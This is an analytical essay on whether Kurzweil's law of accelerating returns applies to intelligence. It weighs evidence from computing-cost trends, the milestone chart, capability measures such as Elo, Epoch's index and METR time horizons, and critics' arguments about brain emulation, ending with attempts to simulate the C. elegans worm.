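# Whether accelerating returns would extend to intelligence itself

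## The argument from faster computers to faster-growing intelligence

The law of accelerating returns is the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil's thesis that evolutionary processes, among which he counts technology, improve at an exponential rate or faster because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He set it out mainly in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil used the law to forecast that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that around 2045 change will become so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life, a period he calls the Singularity. The forecast centres on the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones.

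Hardly anyone disputes that computers have been getting cheaper and faster for more than a century. Concluding that intelligence, in machines or in people, would speed up in the same way requires several further steps of argument.

"Returns" usually means how much improvement a given amount of effort or resources produces, and returns accelerate when each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger. Kurzweil uses the word more loosely, for the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of a process as it rises over time. Returns can therefore rise in Kurzweil's sense while falling in the usual one. For example, a technology may improve faster every year only because more people and money go into it, while each hour of work yields less improvement than before.

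### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. In exponential growth, the increase is proportional to the size already reached, so the doubling time stays constant. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of a bank account paying 1 percent a year. Super-exponential growth eventually exceeds every exponential because its growth rate rises without limit. Singular growth is super-exponential growth whose mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, all four start from 1.

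| Kind of growth | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 1 a year) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential (doubles every year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential (one doubling in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, and so on) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | about 2.1 billion |
| Singular (5 divided by the years left until year 5) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |

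The singular row equals the linear row in year 4 and has no finite value in year 5. A short run of data can therefore show modest growth and still belong to a singular curve. Kurzweil wrote in the book that growth rates would stay finite but become so extreme that they would look like a rupture to people without enhanced minds. His Singularity is therefore not singular growth in this sense, despite its name.

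### Kurzweil's law and the evidence for it

The law of accelerating returns starts from positive feedback. Each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so progress speeds up. For example, engineers use computers to design new computers. Investment adds a second feedback loop, because people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this raises the rate of exponential growth itself.

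Each method, which Kurzweil calls a "paradigm", follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it exhausts its potential. Kurzweil claims that a new paradigm takes over as the old one levels off, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to one continuing exponential. In computing he counts five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

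A small mathematical model in the essay makes it clearer where the acceleration is supposed to come from. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = cW,

where c is a constant, and the solution is an ordinary exponential. The first feedback loop by itself therefore produces a constant doubling time. Kurzweil next lets total spending on computing, N, grow exponentially on its own account, so that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N times V:

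dW/dt = cNW.

The growth rate itself grows exponentially in this model, entirely because budgets rise. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth, which is a form of super-exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay has the square of time in the exponent, which gives slower growth, but the equation does yield the double exponential.) The model also assumes that a unit of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, so it doesn't account for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out.

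Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. On his figures, this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. His second example is DNA sequencing. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and some doubted that the whole genome could be done in fifteen years. The project finished slightly early. His third example is brain imaging. In the essay he says only that scanners improve with each generation, but by 2005 he estimated that their resolution and bandwidth doubled every year. He expected engineers to learn the brain's methods from these scans and reuse them in machines.

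Beyond these series, Kurzweil makes a much wider claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Unlike calculations per dollar, "progress" in general has no unit, and this wider claim has drawn most of the criticism.

### The inference in five premises

To get from these trends to intelligence that grows ever faster, the argument needs the following premises.

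1. Computing power and the tools for measuring brains have improved exponentially.
2. They will continue to do so for long enough.
3. Enough computing, with knowledge of the brain or without it, yields human-level intelligence.
4. Such intelligence can improve intelligence.
5. Each gain makes the next one quicker.

"Long enough" in premise 2 depends on how much computing a brain performs. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He later settled on 10^16. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he explained that four ways of estimating the figure had given between 10^14 and 10^16 and that he took the top of the range to be cautious. Under exponential growth, a tenfold error in the estimate would change the time needed by only a few doublings.

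The timetable in the 2005 book follows from such numbers. Supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer would have it by about 2020. Software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. Kurzweil kept both main dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

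Kurzweil considers fast hardware necessary but not sufficient. Premise 3 also relies on finding what he calls the software of intelligence, mainly by studying the brain. To support premises 4 and 5, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and among the first things they would invent is technology to make themselves even more intelligent. Machines could do this because they could read and rewrite their own designs. People would share in the growth through devices in the brain, since Kurzweil regards biological intelligence as practically fixed in capacity and expects only the artificial part to grow.

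Some of these premises could hold while others fail. If human-level AI arrived by a route that depended little on the historical curves, premises 4 and 5 would still need to be addressed. Even if premises 1 and 2 had always held, that would establish nothing about premise 5. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) states the condition for premise 5, which is that technological capabilities must consistently accumulate faster than the difficulties increase.

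### The milestone chart

The most contested evidence for the law is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in the 2005 book. It plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how many years ago each happened and how many years passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line.

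Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with most of Kurzweil's argument, noticed that Kurzweil's trend line stopped about thirty years before Drum was writing. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, which they plainly were not.

The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, traces the oddity to how the chart is built. On such a line, the gap between an event and the next one is roughly proportional to how long ago the event happened. Gaps that shrink in that proportion have a finite sum, so infinitely many events must fall before time zero, which is whatever day someone draws the chart. Kelly writes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, he would have found the singularity due in 1800. The chart therefore has the form of singular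 growth, but the date of the singularity moves with the observer. Kelly adds that a plain exponential on ordinary axes has a similar defect, since it appears to shoot upwards wherever the plot ends.

Kurzweil replied to Drum by email, and to Kelly in the 2006 response, that such a line can't validly be extended because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot run into the future. A forecast, he argued, needs a linear time axis. On this account, the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. This correctly answers Drum, but it also means that the chart doesn't support premise 2.

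Kurzweil's chart is doubtful evidence even of past acceleration. The biologist PZ Myers, on Freethought Blogs, criticised its choice of events. Kurzweil enters printing and the experimental method as one event, and the genus *Homo*, *Homo erectus* and specialised stone tools as another; listing them separately would move the points off the line. The biological entries cover narrower groups as they approach the present, from the class of mammals to our own subspecies. The chart also omits successive stone-tool traditions, the smelting of copper and iron, and vaccination. Myers attributes the pattern to familiarity. People know recent innovations in detail and lump distant ones together, so older events seem sparser whatever the real pace was.

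To counter the charge of hand-picking, the book includes a second chart, which shows the same trend in fifteen combined lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. But the physicist Theodore Modis had collected the lists for his own work, and in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he acknowledged their weaknesses. Only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One had reached him without dates, which he filled in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from weak sources, such as a biology professor's class assignment from the internet. Only Sagan's list covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with dates.

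I think the decisive weakness is that even fifteen independent lists could not remove a bias that all their compilers shared. Modis raises this possibility at the end of his chapter, noting that if events seem less important the longer ago they happened, that alone would be enough to produce the pattern.

Modis also used the milestones to make a forecast. An exponential curve fitted to them put the next three in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with new ones arriving every six days by 2022. A logistic curve, which levels off, put the next in 2033. Modis later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three had appeared. This result depends on what counts as a milestone. Counting the language models of the early 2020s as one would change it, but milestones would still be far less frequent than one every six days.

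### S-curves and the missing knee

Modis's main objection goes to premise 2 and does not need the milestones. Natural growth, he argues, follows the logistic equation,

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M),

where M is a ceiling and α sets the steepness. Growth is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains. Far below the ceiling the curve is almost the same as an exponential. By the time the exponential runs 15 percent above it, the logistic curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so a series that has just begun to bend has about a sevenfold increase left.

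Kurzweil often writes of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth turns explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when one changes the scale of the vertical axis. Modis therefore charitably interprets the knee as the moment when growth starts to affect society seriously. He places that moment at 7 to 13 percent of each one's ceiling for US oil production, transistor counts and world population. By that definition, at most a 14-fold increase would remain after the knee, far too little for a Singularity.

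This bound is weaker than it looks. Modis constrained the fitted curve for transistors to level off by the late 2020s, so the ceiling did not come from the data. Computing as a whole is also a counterexample, because banks and airlines depended on computers by the 1970s, and the computing a dollar buys has since grown by far more than 14 times.

Kurzweil grants that every paradigm follows an S-curve and levels off, so continued growth depends on a new paradigm taking over each time. Modis's better point is that a chain of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve, as the successive waves of Italian railway building did. Both accept that growth has a ceiling. Kurzweil places it at the physical limit on how much computation matter and energy can support, which he thinks will not matter this century. Modis expects people to stop wanting more computing power long before that, much as they stopped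 wanting thinner pocket calculators. The four successful transitions between paradigms favour Kurzweil, but four is a small number, and commercial processors in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm.

### Computing per dollar since 2001

The case for premises 1 and 2 depends on the measured series. Even Myers does not dispute Kurzweil on processor speed. Kurzweil's 2001 essay includes a formula for computing power per $1,000, fitted to the twentieth-century machines, which can be checked against later hardware.

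The formula predicts about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for 2025. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card suited to running neural networks, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, or a little over $1,000 in 2000 dollars. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 10^14 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic and about 3 × 10^15 in 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but adequate for many neural networks. The formula predicted those speeds for 2016 and 2021, so hardware is about eight years behind by the 32-bit measure and four years behind by the 4-bit measure.

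The shape of the curve matters more than the delay. Counting from the formula's value for 2000, computing per dollar has grown exponentially and fast, doubling about every 15 months on the more generous measure and every 20 months on the stricter one. But the formula also predicts a shrinking doubling time, from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 in 2025, and there is no sign of this in the hardware data. At list prices, the RTX 5090 offers almost the same 32-bit speed per dollar as its 2022 predecessor, so the recent gain came mostly from lower-precision arithmetic. For 2026 the formula gives 1.1 × 10^17, more than double its value for the year before, and nothing in the record suggests such a pace. One line of graphics cards is a rough gauge, and large buyers pay other prices for other chips. Still, premise 1 holds as a claim about exponential growth in computing, while the stronger claim of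 double exponential growth has fit the data poorly since Kurzweil made it.

Premise 2 doesn't need the stronger claim, because it only requires the trend to last until brain-scale computing is available. Supercomputers have already reached that point. Japan's K computer exceeded 10^16 operations per second in November 2011, a year after the date in Kurzweil's book. Hardware costing $1,000 would need about two more doublings to reach the same speed on the more generous measure, and seven on the stricter one.

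## What it means to say that intelligence is growing faster

We can check whether computing speed has doubled because it has a unit and a true zero, but intelligence has neither. When Kurzweil imagines scientists a thousand times more intelligent than today's, he assumes a scale that allows such a ratio, and no such scale is widely accepted. Without a scale, the claim that intelligence is accelerating is neither true nor false, because the same improvements can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

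### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three ways for a system to surpass the human intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom estimated that a brain emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, much as people are cleverer than other animals.

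Speed and numbers at least have units, but neither converts simply into quality. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, points out that a company can roughly halve a model's response time by giving it more hardware, but that few people would then call the model smarter. But speed matters at the extremes. A one-second answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, is generally more useful than a better answer that takes the later GPT-5 a year.

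Extra copies help most with work that divides into independent parts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. Debugging a complex system is a long task, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

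Much of the recent mathematical work on the intelligence explosion concerns the number and speed of AI systems. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these models often track computational efficiency, so they describe growth in the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of hardware supplies. He calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. An explosion of intelligence itself still has to be modelled.

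According to Ord, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. On this definition, intelligence is the skill gained per unit of input, and the inputs include training data, computing and built-in knowledge. Of two programs that play chess equally well, the one that needed a thousand practice games would be more intelligent than the one that needed ten million. A model could therefore become much more capable without becoming more intelligent if its developers had only spent more on training it. Calculating skill per unit of input still requires a unit of skill.

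### Ordering and measuring

A test can show that one mind is better than another without showing by how much. If one pupil answers six out of ten maths questions correctly and another answers four, the first is probably better at maths. But as Lewis says, it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50 percent better.

Claims about growth require more than a ranking. Saying that progress has sped up means comparing the sizes of two gains, which requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, where each unit always represents the same amount. Saying that something has doubled or is growing exponentially requires a ratio scale, which is an interval scale with a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale because it starts from absolute zero.

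IQ is a ranking presented as an interval scale. In a classical test, psychologists add up each person's correct answers, rank the totals and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means that a person did better than about 98 percent of the reference group, not that they are 30 percent more intelligent than average. Lewis shows this by moving the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, which changes nothing of substance. Someone with an IQ of 145 would then score 3, which is infinitely many times the average. Equal gaps in IQ needn't be equal differences in intelligence either, since the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the scores are fitted to a bell curve. IQ is still useful, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and it predicts school and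 job performance fairly well. But if everyone became far more intelligent overnight and psychologists recalibrated the test, the average would still be 100.

Chess ratings do have a firm meaning, and they show how much the choice of scale matters. The Elo system converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

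A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent. The formula implies that A's odds against B are 10^(lead/400) to 1, so an Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds. If a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly while its odds of beating that opponent grow by a factor of 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, every year. At that rate, the odds double about every 2.4 years.

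| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,623 to 1 | 99.98% |

The same thirty years of progress are linear in the second column, exponential in the third and almost at a standstill in the fourth.

In the second of Princeton CITP's posts on the Singularity, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against the intelligence explosion. Computer chess ratings had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. Felten reasoned that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially better designers will yield only linear improvements in design. Ord's observation that Elo is a logarithm undercuts the "only", since one can equally well call the same progress exponential.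 But Felten's underlying question of how much sooner a better designer finishes the next design remains, because neither ratings nor odds measure that.

### What the measures of AI count

Effective compute, one of three measures that dominate the discussion of AI progress, is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If new software reaches the same result with half the computing, effective compute doubles. This is a true ratio scale, but it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts its growth at about tenfold a year, though that figure comes from a footnote and is only a rough guide. The post also cites an estimate that physical computing power has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, which would leave roughly a threefold annual gain for software.

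Ord doubts that unlimited growth in effective compute would produce systems that excel at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. More computing might not help much with tasks whose output nobody can reliably score.

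The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, it draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and uses at least four scores for each model. Its central equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent. With α at 1, a model that scores 88 percent lies two units above the benchmark and one that scores 27 percent lies one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, has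 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

The record score on this index has risen linearly since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. As of 1 September 2026, the highest score in its data was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. As with Elo, linear growth on this index means exponential growth in the odds of success on a given benchmark, because each added point multiplies those odds by a fixed factor.

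Lewis objects that the distances between models depend on the S-shaped function σ, which Epoch chose by convention. Other S-shaped functions fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently, although the broad trend would look much the same. More seriously, skill at answering benchmark questions is only loosely tied to the abilities people care about. If the index rose without limit, models would approach perfect scores on every existing benchmark, but we would still learn little about work that no benchmark covers.

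METR's time horizon measures AI ability in a more familiar unit, human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human working time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes how difficult the tasks are for people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

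METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019 and every 130.8 days for models released since 2023. The faster rate is about sevenfold growth a year. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, the usual form of singular growth. The measurements have become less certain as the models have improved. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. Estimates below that level also depend on the method used, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50 percent horizon by 10 to 15 percent.

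*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, an update that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

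Lewis argues that the exponential growth of the time horizon may come from the human side of the measurement rather than from exponential growth in intelligence. The time people need rises steeply as tasks get harder for them, and it depends on who is doing the task. METR's own engineers finished some tasks from maintaining METR's code about ten times faster than contractors did, but hardly anyone would call them ten times more intelligent. In METR's data, solving another 6 percent of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in the number of tasks solved appear as exponential growth in hours. It would also be strange to read the hours literally, because the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, which would make this one update a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI. Lewis concedes that hours could still be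 the right unit for economic purposes, because employers pay for labour by the hour.

Even as a measure of useful work, a horizon measured on test tasks may not apply to real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. If so, the measures differ in doubling time as well as level, whereas a constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged.

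### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Ord's discussion of measures starts from the fact that some quantities can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, an AI system that completes 95 percent of its tasks correctly and gains one percentage point a year will make no mistakes after five years. Its average number of tasks per failure rises from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, and is infinite in year 5. Apart from a factor of 20, these values match the singular row in the earlier table of growth curves, even though reliability rises only in a straight line to 100 percent.

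Physicists call such an infinity a coordinate singularity. Equations for black holes once gave infinite values at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that the choice of coordinates was responsible. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the test, however long they are. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing.

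Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, but reliability and time between failures are not, because reliability cannot exceed 100 percent. If one measure has singular growth, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, any similar measure does too. However, similar measures can differ in whether their growth is linear, exponential or super-exponential.

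Felten supposed that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which makes it grow barely faster than linearly, and concluded that there would be no explosion. But if his unit of intelligence resembles an Elo point, the same progress can also be measured as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The odds then grow at a percentage rate proportional to the logarithm of the rating, which rises without limit, so they grow super-exponentially. Felten's equation rules out singular growth on either scale, because both quantities remain finite at every date, but growth is barely faster than linear only on the scale he used.

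Changing the scale of a measure doesn't affect rankings, or the date on which a system first passes a given test, as long as the new scale keeps the same order. A sudden change of pace is also fairly robust. If a quantity abruptly starts rising twice as fast, any smooth function of it does the same at that moment, so taking logarithms can't create or remove the break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40 percent that October. These breaks are therefore more informative than the general shape of either curve.

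The breaks in the METR and ECI trends could come from changes in the mix of test tasks, and Lewis suspects that they do. METR took its shortest tasks from one collection and most of the others from another. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the first collection to the second, and the break does occur at about that point. Many new reasoning benchmarks also entered the ECI from 2024 onwards, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Lewis describes this evidence as far from conclusive. Epoch AI considers the acceleration clear, though *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, its report, cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. Even if the break is real, accelerating returns would require the pace to keep rising,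 and the ECI record has followed a straight line since the break.

### What a testable claim has to specify

Anyone claiming that intelligence is growing faster must first specify whether they mean the ability of one model on fixed hardware, the combined output of all its copies, or the skill gained per unit of input. They must then choose a measure and, if it is a time horizon, a success rate. At 50 percent success, the gain in time horizon from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 exceeded all earlier progress combined, but at 80 percent it was only about 40 percent as large as that earlier progress.

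Whether progress seems to be accelerating also depends on which models are compared. In spring 2026 Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, but it was on trend on an estimate of Epoch's index. Todd thought the two indices might use different mixes of benchmarks, but a reader pointed out that the estimate was converted from Anthropic's figures, so both results came from the same data. The main difference was that Anthropic's version compared Mythos with earlier Anthropic models, while the estimate of Epoch's index compared it with the whole field. Anthropic had been behind on the index, and a company that is catching up with competitors appears to be accelerating when its models are compared only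 with each other.

Todd also listed observations that would help settle the question, including whether the next one or two major releases would score above the ECI trend. By this test, the acceleration had not continued. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5 when Epoch's trend line was at 162.0, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 161.6, about two points below the line.

The natural way to test whether each gain makes the next one quicker is to measure the time between gains. Researchers can fix an improvement in advance, such as halving the computing needed to reach a certain benchmark score, and record how long each successive halving takes. Ord similarly recommends tracking the generation time, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up research at one company. Such a comparison must also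 hold staff and computing constant, or correct for their growth, to separate accelerating returns from rising budgets. Halving times measure efficiency on tasks that models can already do. To test whether capability is accelerating, researchers would need a list of tasks that no model can yet do, drawn up before anyone knows which will be solved first.

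## Whether more computing power and better brain scans bring more intelligence

Premise 3 allows two routes to human-level intelligence. Engineers could learn how the brain works and copy its methods, as Kurzweil expected, or they could give some other kind of system enough computing power. The best-known critics of the premise wrote in 2011 and focused on the first route. Most of the progress since then has come from the second, so some of their objections have held up better than others.

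### Exponential data and slow understanding

In *The Singularity is Far* (2011), David Linden, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees with Kurzweil that microscopes, brain scanners and DNA sequencers have improved exponentially, and that the mind resides entirely in the brain or nervous system. He disagrees with what he thinks is an unstated assumption of Kurzweil's, that exponentially growing data about the brain will bring exponentially growing understanding of it. Kurzweil needed something like that assumption because he expected people to be able to "upload" a mind, meaning to copy its memories and skills into a computer, by the late 2030s.

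Kurzweil counts DNA sequencing as a success story, but Linden uses it against him. Biologists learned from the finished human genome that duplicated stretches of chromosome are more common than they had thought, and that people have fewer genes than predicted but regulate them in more complex ways. These findings were useful, but nobody could tell from the sequence how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. Linden thinks the discovery that chemical tags on DNA can silence genes was a bigger advance, and it came from small laboratory projects rather than giant datasets. He sees the same pattern in neuroscience. The Allen Brain Atlas maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Researchers value it as a tool, but it has led to few sudden insights.

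Linden calls the growth of understanding "stubbornly linear", though understanding has no unit, so its growth can't strictly be linear or exponential. A year earlier, The NESS (2010), a sceptics' website, had explained more exactly that the genome was a favourable example for Kurzweil because its last tenth was about as hard to decode as its first, so faster sequencing meant faster progress. If each gain in understanding the brain is much harder than the one before, exponentially better tools could still produce only slow progress.

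In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They call this the "complexity brake". They add that discoveries come irregularly, and that some force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. They conclude that nobody could write the software for a Singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

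AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) divides Allen and Greaves's argument into three possible sources of that software: understanding the brain, duplicating it without fully understanding it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They considered all three unlikely by 2045. They thought duplication would fail because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. AI Impacts found the argument too qualitative to settle the matter, because knowing that progress is slow and the distance long isn't enough to determine whether it will be covered by a given date.

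### Three replies

Kurzweil answered Allen a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book. One of those arguments is that the genome contains the brain's design and so limits how complex that design can be. Kurzweil calculated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, of which roughly half concern the brain. Many computer programs are larger. The brain's trillions of connections, he argued, must therefore come largely from repeating a limited number of patterns.

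However, this calculation limits only the length of the instructions for growing a brain, and short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Cells carry out those instructions through chemistry that nobody can simulate starting from the genome, and experience then changes the wiring. Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding how it processes information, so he needed at least some of the insight that Linden thought would come slowly.

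Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, argued instead that reproducing a brain doesn't require understanding it. In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, Cannon (2011) concedes to Linden that understanding grows linearly, but argues that people can ride a bicycle without knowing the physics, and that a copied gene works whether or not anyone knows why. A computer might likewise reproduce a brain from a sufficiently detailed scan. Cannon made the same reply to Allen in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*.

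The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, agreed that Kurzweil seemed too optimistic. But he thought Linden should have estimated how far along neuroscience was, since even linear progress eventually reaches its goal. If neuroscience had covered 20 percent of the distance and was covering another 5 percent per decade, for example, it would need 160 more years. Hanson also thought Linden had set the goal too high. To emulate a brain, researchers need good models of how each cell's output and internal state respond to its inputs, but they don't need to know how billions of such cells together produce perception or decisions.

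Cannon's version of the claim is that a brain copy requires a detailed scan, while Hanson's also requires a working model of every kind of cell. Researchers have been testing both versions on a very small animal.

### A worm with 300 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. In 1986 the biologist John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. The project took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens through printed microscope images. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells.

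A lack of computing power did not hold up the simulation of this worm. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. If a wiring diagram and computing power were enough, someone could have simulated the worm decades ago.

Attempts to simulate the worm have so far reproduced only fragments of its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) traces these attempts from a 1991 model of crawling to the present. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl but not learn or navigate by smell or temperature. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that carry electric current into and out of a cell), and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. Its virtual worm zigzags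 towards a chemical attractant much as a real one does. Its developers still have to add the rest of the neurons and almost all other behaviour.

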